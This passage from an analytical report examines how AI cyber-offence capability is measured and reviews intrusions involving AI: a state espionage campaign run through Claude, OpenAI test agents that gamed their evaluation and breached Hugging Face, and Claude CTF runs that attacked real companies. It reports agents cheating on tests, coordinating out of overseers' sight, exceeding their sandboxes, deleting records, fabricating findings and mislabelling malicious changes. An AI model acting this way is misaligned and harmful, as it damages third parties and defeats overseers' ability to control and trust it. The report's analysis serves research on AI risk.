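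Consistent errors do not cancel out, and they are most likely on long tasks, because few people have done them often enough to judge how long they take. Peters relied more on AI for the estimates as the tasks grew longer and more complex. METR's January note credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with a related warning that a consistent error in the lengths of METR's longer tasks, most of which lacked human timings, could have distorted its view of how much progress sped up in 2025. Experts would have even less to check their estimates against for campaigns, because the people who know how many hours Volt Typhoon's operators worked are unlikely to publish the figure.

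Even with accurate timings, the measured horizon would depend on which tasks were included. METR warns that the horizon varies between kinds of work by orders of magnitude. It was 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen than for software and mathematics. OpenAI found no relationship between the price of freelance programming jobs, which should roughly reflect the hours they take, and how often a model could do them. METR has not found an explanation for this. If task length sometimes fails to predict difficulty even in programming, it may be a poor guide to the difficulty of work as different as staying hidden.

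*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the strongest case that horizons shrink on real work. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published on AI use in their own research. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks a program can mark, and so leave out the messiness of real jobs.

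The size of the gap is open to dispute. Naam derived the longer horizons from an index that combines many benchmarks, so they are not METR's measurements of those models. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Still, both companies' figures show a gap in the same direction, and METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. An intrusion into a defended organisation is probably among the messier kinds of work.

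Peters defends the measure more modestly, as a way to make progress understandable. A policymaker who hears that models can complete a six-minute hacking task half the time knows roughly what that means, and can ask what would change if it became an hour or a day. A percentage score on Cybench is much harder to interpret. This is a good argument for publishing horizons for the task lengths that evaluators have measured. It is weaker for campaigns, because "a six-month horizon" sounds equally clear but could mean several different things.

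### Cyber ranges as long tasks

A cyber range is a natural candidate for a longer task. The Last Ones would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, much longer than AISI's longest single-skill task. AISI has not used its ranges to estimate horizons, and said in May 2026 that this was because it had only two.

Two ranges are too few because the success rate on each gives only one point, and a curve through one or two points could have almost any slope. The later Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Taken literally, that would put its 50% horizon somewhere above 20 hours, but a different range of the same length might have given 2 in 10 or 10 in 10. AISI would need several ranges at each of several lengths, and it spent five months on Zero Energy alone.

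Adding active defenders would make a range more like a campaign, but its length would be harder to measure. On an undefended network, an expert who keeps working will probably finish eventually, so the time taken is a fair measure of difficulty. On a defended one, the expert may get caught after two hours, and METR's method would discard that attempt and average the times of those who got through. A network whose defenders catch nine experts in ten could then have the same length as one where nobody is caught. Calculating a time horizon also requires assuming that a task is equally hard each time, but defenders learn from the last attempt.

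Longer ranges would still be useful as separate tests, for example of whether a model can keep an accurate picture of a large network over several days. Their results might be easier to interpret as a success rate against a described network than as a number of hours.

### Ord's constant failure rate

All these approaches require new tests, but Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a way to get more from the existing ones. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggests that a model has the same chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. The version Forethought published compares this to radioactive decay. The pattern may arise because a task consists of many steps, and failing any one of them can end the attempt.

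Under this model, the 50% horizon is a half-life. An AI with a 50% horizon of 10 hours completes half of all 10-hour tasks, a quarter of 20-hour tasks and an eighth of 30-hour tasks. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5 to the power of *t*/*T*, where *T* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, because 0.5 to the power of 0.32 is about 0.8. For the same AI, the 80% horizon would be about 3.2 hours and the 99% horizon less than 9 minutes.

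Ord's model can estimate the time horizon at high success rates from a single measurement at 50%. This is attractive for studying campaigns, because a long hidden operation is presumably among the critical work that METR says is worth handing over only at success rates of 98% or more. To measure a 99% horizon directly, METR says it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

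Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's results using the Weibull distribution, a more flexible curve with an additional number, *k*, for how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if *k* is 1, as Ord had assumed, and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his constant-rate hypothesis was probably wrong.

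The change has large effects away from the 50% point. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 times the 50% horizon, less than half of what the constant rate implies. For a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, the constant rate gives a 0.1% chance of success, while Hamilton's curve gives about 6%. Human professionals had a k of about 0.37, which gives about 20%. So a person could do much better on much longer work than a model with the same 50% horizon.

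The measured failure rate can fall over time even if a model does not become more reliable as it works on a task. METR's tasks vary in difficulty for reasons other than length, and if each had its own constant failure rate, the average over all of them would still fall. GPT-5 always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at others of similar length, which suggests that this variation is large.

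Hamilton also criticises METR's logistic curve for predicting almost no errors on very short tasks, since even the best systems make occasional random mistakes. But Ord reports that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's. The two curves give similar results near the middle but very different ones at the ends. Hamilton's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as METR's, and the data aren't enough to tell which is right. Ord slightly prefers Hamilton's curve because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

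Better data could reduce that uncertainty for software tasks. Campaigns pose a larger difficulty because Ord's rate is measured per minute of human work on tasks that nobody is defending, and "failure" means that the model did not finish. An intruder can do every piece of work correctly and still lose the campaign because an employee notices an unfamiliar phone on an account, even in a week when the intruder does no work.

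## What intrusions involving AI have shown

In real intrusions, unlike most tests, nobody has prepared the targets for the attacker, staff may notice the attack, and detection has consequences. Companies have described a few cases in enough detail to compare with the tests. In 2025, a state group used Anthropic's Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Earlier that year, several Claude models working on CTFs attacked real organisations unrelated to the exercise.

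| | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face breach | Claude test incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed it | A Chinese state group, according to Anthropic | Nobody; the agents organised it themselves | Nobody; the models were looking for flags |
| Known length | Several days at least; no published start date | About two days inside Hugging Face | 10 to 34 hours of work per run |
| What AI did | Most of the work, from reconnaissance to sorting stolen data | All of the attack | All of the attack |
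| What people decided | The targets, the move to each new stage and what to take | How to set up the test, and whether to stop it | How to set up the test |
| Who discovered it | Anthropic, from activity on its own service | Hugging Face; OpenAI recognised its own agents a week later | Anthropic, by searching its records |
| Needs it bears on most | Chaining and judgment | Chaining and adapting to defenders | Judgment |

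### A state campaign run through Claude

Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and named the group behind it GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

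The operators built a scaffold around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical jobs, gave the jobs to several copies of Claude, and tracked the results. They got Claude to do this work by posing as security testers. Claude studied the targets, found and exploited flaws, moved through the networks, and sorted the stolen data by its likely value. Nearly all its tools were ordinary ones that anyone can download.

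People chose the targets and approved the move from studying a network to attacking it, the use of stolen login details, and the final selection of data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person then reviewed the result in two to ten minutes. If each review takes ten minutes, one operator could in principle keep 24 intrusions going at once when Claude works for four hours between reviews, or six when it works for one hour. At either rate, a small team could handle about 30 targets, which fits the view that AI matters most for speed and scale.

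The operators probably spent longer checking results than those figures imply. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have login details that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic says the operators had to validate every result carefully, and considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Without those checks, an operator might have sent a false report to the government that ordered the campaign.

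Claude could resume its work in new sessions over several days, and it documented everything so that another operator could take over. Anthropic also found signs that, after the first round of spying, the group handed its continuing access to other teams for longer operations. If so, the AI broke in and did the first search, and the group gave other teams the part that needs the most patience. Those teams may have used AI too, but Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude.

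### How much Anthropic's evidence proves

Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work is open to dispute. The company based it on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, which at times came several per second. Requests that fast must have come from software, but an ordinary scanning program can also send many per second without making any decisions. Records of Claude's reasoning and actions would be better evidence of how independently it worked, but Anthropic's report includes none.

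It is also unclear what the percentage measures. Anthropic describes AI's part as a share of "tactical" work and the people's part as 10 to 20% of total effort. If an intrusion took 1,000 commands and five human approvals, the AI would do more than 99% of the actions, but a person could still stop the intrusion by withholding one approval. The total also can't include work that Anthropic couldn't observe, such as building the scaffold, deciding which organisations mattered to the government, or maintaining access afterwards.

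Other investigators can check little of Anthropic's account, because the company named no victims, did not explain why it attributed the group to China, and published no technical traces that other companies could search for in their own records. Anthropic also sells the model involved and used the report to recommend AI for defence. But it had no commercial reason to reveal that its model invented findings, which makes that part of the account more credible.

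The evidence shows that a group of people used Claude for most of the technical steps of real intrusions, but not how the model would have done without human help. Irregular's results from late 2025 suggest that it would have done much worse, because no model the company tested could solve any of its multi-stage scenarios. With people at the main decision points, a purpose-built scaffold and 30 targets to choose from, a group could succeed several times with a model of that generation.

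### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The Hugging Face breach had no human operators. It began in ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program by exploiting one specified flaw. Starting on 7 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, some with budgets that let them run for days. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet.

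Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed were among those 198. Agents that could not solve their own tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages in a shared internal system.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

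OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR found that most were more interested in how the test would be marked. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they expected a reviewer to read their records and disqualify them. They hoped to learn from Hugging Face's systems how the review worked. OpenAI had no such review, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

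The attack itself moved quickly. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face account credentials left exposed on the internet. The agents read files from the company's systems early the next morning and ran their own commands there that afternoon. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrative access to several clusters of machines. OpenAI's investigators found that agents had run commands on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

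AISI's models started inside the network, whether by design or by accident, so the range results did not show whether they could break in from outside. These agents entered a working company from outside, which only human attackers had previously been shown to do, and then connected the steps themselves. They also found flaws that nobody had known about.

The breach also shows what agents can do together, which tests of one agent at a time don't measure. GPT-5.6 Sol worked alone on Zero Energy and did not solve it in any run. At Hugging Face, a Sol agent took control of a production machine by repeating an attack that another agent had developed, but the system blocked its attempts to go further. METR thinks the agents reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably have missed, however long it ran.

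The agents developed a rough organisation. Some became coordinators and assigned work, and others agreed to stay off a shared system while another agent used it. One agent that was running out of budget passed its notes to a successor, which then handed out hundreds of assignments. These arrangements were fragile. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step and then went ahead. METR's analysis identified eleven agents as the main coordinators of the attack. All of them had stopped by early on 12 July, and activity fell sharply afterwards.

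### What happened when Hugging Face responded

The Hugging Face breach also tested the agents against active defenders, since the company had monitoring and staff. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted monitoring identified the intrusion by connecting several signals. The agents had spread through the company's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that its first response was slower than it wanted.

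Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, about two days after they first read its files. By comparison, Mandiant's median for espionage cases in 2025 was 122 days. Most of the agents had already stopped before Hugging Face shut them out, many of them at the same moment, around 01:30 UTC on 12 July. METR suspects that some outside process shut those agents down. The breach therefore shows what hundreds of agents could do before the company responded, but not how they would have dealt with a sustained response.

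A few agents were still running when their access disappeared. METR found that some waited patiently because they mistook the lockout for an overloaded or broken service and expected it to recover. A human operator would probably have first considered that they had been discovered, because returning after a lockout can give defenders more information.

The agents often tried to get past automated security checks, but METR calls these efforts "fairly myopic" because they mostly dealt with whatever blocked the next step. METR found very little reasoning about how to hide from people, though some agents gave malicious changes dull, misleading descriptions. Hugging Face reports that it had to separate real damage from "decoy activity". METR's evidence suggests that at least some of this activity may have been failed experiments by hundreds of agents working at once, rather than a deliberate attempt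 to mislead Hugging Face's staff.

AI helped the defenders as well. Hugging Face used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work it says would usually take days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material because it looked like an attack. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers. Chismon had argued that defenders cannot let AI act freely on live systems, and this case shows that they can also have trouble using commercial models to analyse past events.

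### CTF runs that reached real organisations

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents across six runs. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January 2026, and extended the search to about 481 million transcripts without finding another case as serious.

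All four incidents happened in CTFs that Irregular had built. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open.

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It took login details, reached a database and deleted records.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious code in a public software registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get into the company's database.
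- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

Claude used only basic techniques in the three incidents from the first report, such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic initially reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest incident was in April, so at least one intrusion had gone unreported for about three months. Each run involved no more than about 34 hours of work, so the delay does not mean Claude spent three months inside a network.

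In July, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as an operational failure, because Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. After studying the records further, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing the flag. Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the run and gave it clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was conclusive.

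The research model's decision to stop is not very reassuring, because the model continued the attack most of the time when Anthropic restarted that run in the same way. Newer models do better but still fail often. In a simulated version of a faulty CTF, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

These are failures of judgment by models that had the technical skill to break in. Similar failures occurred in the other cases. The state group's copies of Claude reported login details that did not work, OpenAI's agents spent days trying to defeat a review that did not exist, and in AISI's July accident an agent deceived real people to solve a simulated puzzle. Short attacks succeeded despite such errors, but a campaign that has to stay hidden can survive fewer of them.

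### What unplanned success says about the tests

Some real organisations are easier to break into than a test network designed to be difficult. In two of the Anthropic incidents, Claude could not reach the fictional target and then broke into a real company. People who think that test scores overstate readiness often assume that the real organisation is the harder target.

However, the models did not have to break into any particular organisation. The research model found one it could enter among about 9,000. The incidents are therefore good evidence of the danger to poorly protected organisations, but they tell us little about whether a model could break into a well-protected organisation that an attacker had chosen in advance.

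They do not provide a success rate either. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but most of the runs may have had no working internet connection, and the models were not supposed to attack anyone outside the exercise. The number measures how rarely a test went wrong in this way, not the chance that Claude can break into a real company.

The Hugging Face breach is more useful for judging tests that lack defenders. The agents got deep into a monitored company before anyone stopped them, so the skill that models show on undefended networks can also do damage on monitored ones. But the agents lost their access in about two days. Both results fit what critics of the tests expected, since they mainly objected that a model's ability to break in doesn't show that it can keep its access.

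It is hard to tell how well protected Hugging Face was. OpenAI says the agents attacked "hardened production environments", and it also uses the word "hardened" to define its highest cybersecurity rating. But the agents had found working login details on the open internet, and Hugging Face tightened several controls afterwards. Hugging Face was probably better defended than the companies in Anthropic's incidents, but nobody has compared its defences with those of a government ministry or Zero Energy.

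Tests of a single model can also underestimate an attacker. The state group combined Claude with human direction, and OpenAI's agents pooled their discoveries. Both did things that tests of single models at the time gave little reason to expect. This supports treating scores as a lower bound on what an attacker can do, at least for breaking into systems and moving between them.

None of the unplanned attacks is good evidence of how well a model could hide if it tried. Nobody had told these agents to avoid being noticed by security staff, so they may have been careless partly because they had no reason to be careful. An instruction might not be enough, though, since the attacker in the April experiment with AI defenders was told to avoid notice and was still noisy. That attacker was an older model. Better evidence would require a test that gives a current model a clear reason to stay hidden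 and penalizes it for being noticed.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

The cases so far are individual intrusions, whereas the warnings that governments issued in autumn 2026 are about the number of attacks. The NCSC's report of 24 November described a marked rise in attacks that used cheap AI models against weaknesses that were not new. Some attackers used illegally resold access to commercial models. The agency said that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

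According to Newsweek, the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure in several sectors worldwide since at least October. The warning shows that an unknown number of groups carried out attacks over about two months, but not how long any intruder stayed inside a network.

The word "persistent" can also mislead here. An attacker who uses software to try to break into the same organisation every night for a month is persistent in the ordinary sense, but keeping access after getting in takes different skills. Hugging Face similarly concludes that autonomous attacks lower the cost of a "patient" campaign. They may, but the attack on Hugging Face is weak evidence for this, because the agents used speed and numbers and the company shut them out within days.

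The autumn rise is the best support so far for the view that AI mainly changes the speed, scale and cost of attacks. It is consistent with the NCSC's earlier forecast that attackers would use AI against known flaws in neglected technology, and with the Anthropic incidents, where basic techniques were enough. Some of the increase could come from better detection or from more victims reporting attacks. Neither warning separates state operators from criminals.

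### What the public record leaves out

Most of the detail about these cases comes from companies that could see the attacker's side. Anthropic had the state group's requests to Claude, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had records of their own tests. Hugging Face, which discovered and disclosed its own breach, had evidence only from the victim's side. It could tell that agents were responsible, but not which model they used or who had launched them. Investigators would face the same limits if a government ran an open model on its own computers.

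The companies with the best evidence also have an interest in how people interpret it. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach is the most independent account, but OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove non-public information. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators affected some decisions about wording and redaction. The period it covered ended on 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the account of what happened before and after that period comes from OpenAI.

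METR's team spent six days on OpenAI's premises with about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR caught these agents making mistakes and adopting the attackers' point of view, and could not rule out that the agents had misled its team. The counts of agents and messages in the transcripts are probably reliable, but the findings about motives and concealment call for more caution.

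Information about how long these intrusions lasted is especially scarce. Anthropic has not published when the state campaign began, how long the group stayed in any network, or what happened to the access it handed over. The record may also be too recent to include a long intrusion. GPT-6 Astra, the first model to solve Zero Energy, came out after July 2026. If an operation using a model that capable had begun on 1 October 2026 and gone unnoticed for 122 days, the victim would discover it at the end of January 2027.

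### Whether AI has run a long campaign alone

None of these cases shows AI running a months-long intrusion campaign on its own. The state group had people make the main decisions and apparently handed long-term access to other teams. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed no human direction, but they were in the company's systems for only about two days and had no plan to stay.

The closest case happened inside OpenAI. Its agents first left one another messages in a shared internal system on 12 May 2026, and some had gained administrator access to it by 26 June. OpenAI removed them in early July and installed a clean copy of the system, but new agents started another message board within days and later regained control. OpenAI's staff shut the activity down on 20 July, about ten weeks after the first message.

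Different agents came and went over the ten weeks, with none working throughout, and some used what earlier ones had left behind. On 19 July, for example, agents running on a different model found secret keys from the earlier attacks and used them to regain administrator access. This suggests one way AI could keep access for months even if no single agent can stay coherent that long, because each new agent needs to find and understand only what the last one left.

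The agents' activity still falls well short of a campaign, because they had separate tasks and no common purpose over the ten weeks, and they were not hidden. An OpenAI team saw some of the activity in late May. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents generated so much traffic that the shared system went down. OpenAI now accepts that some of these early signs could have led to a faster response.

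The agents were able to keep operating because the people who saw them did not understand how serious the activity was. State operators have benefited from the same mistake. CISA's analysts found Salt Typhoon on federal networks without recognising the larger campaign. An AI system might therefore stay in a poorly run network for a long time without being especially stealthy. Against a target like FireEye, where one unfamiliar phone prompted an investigation, it would need restraint that none of these agents showed.
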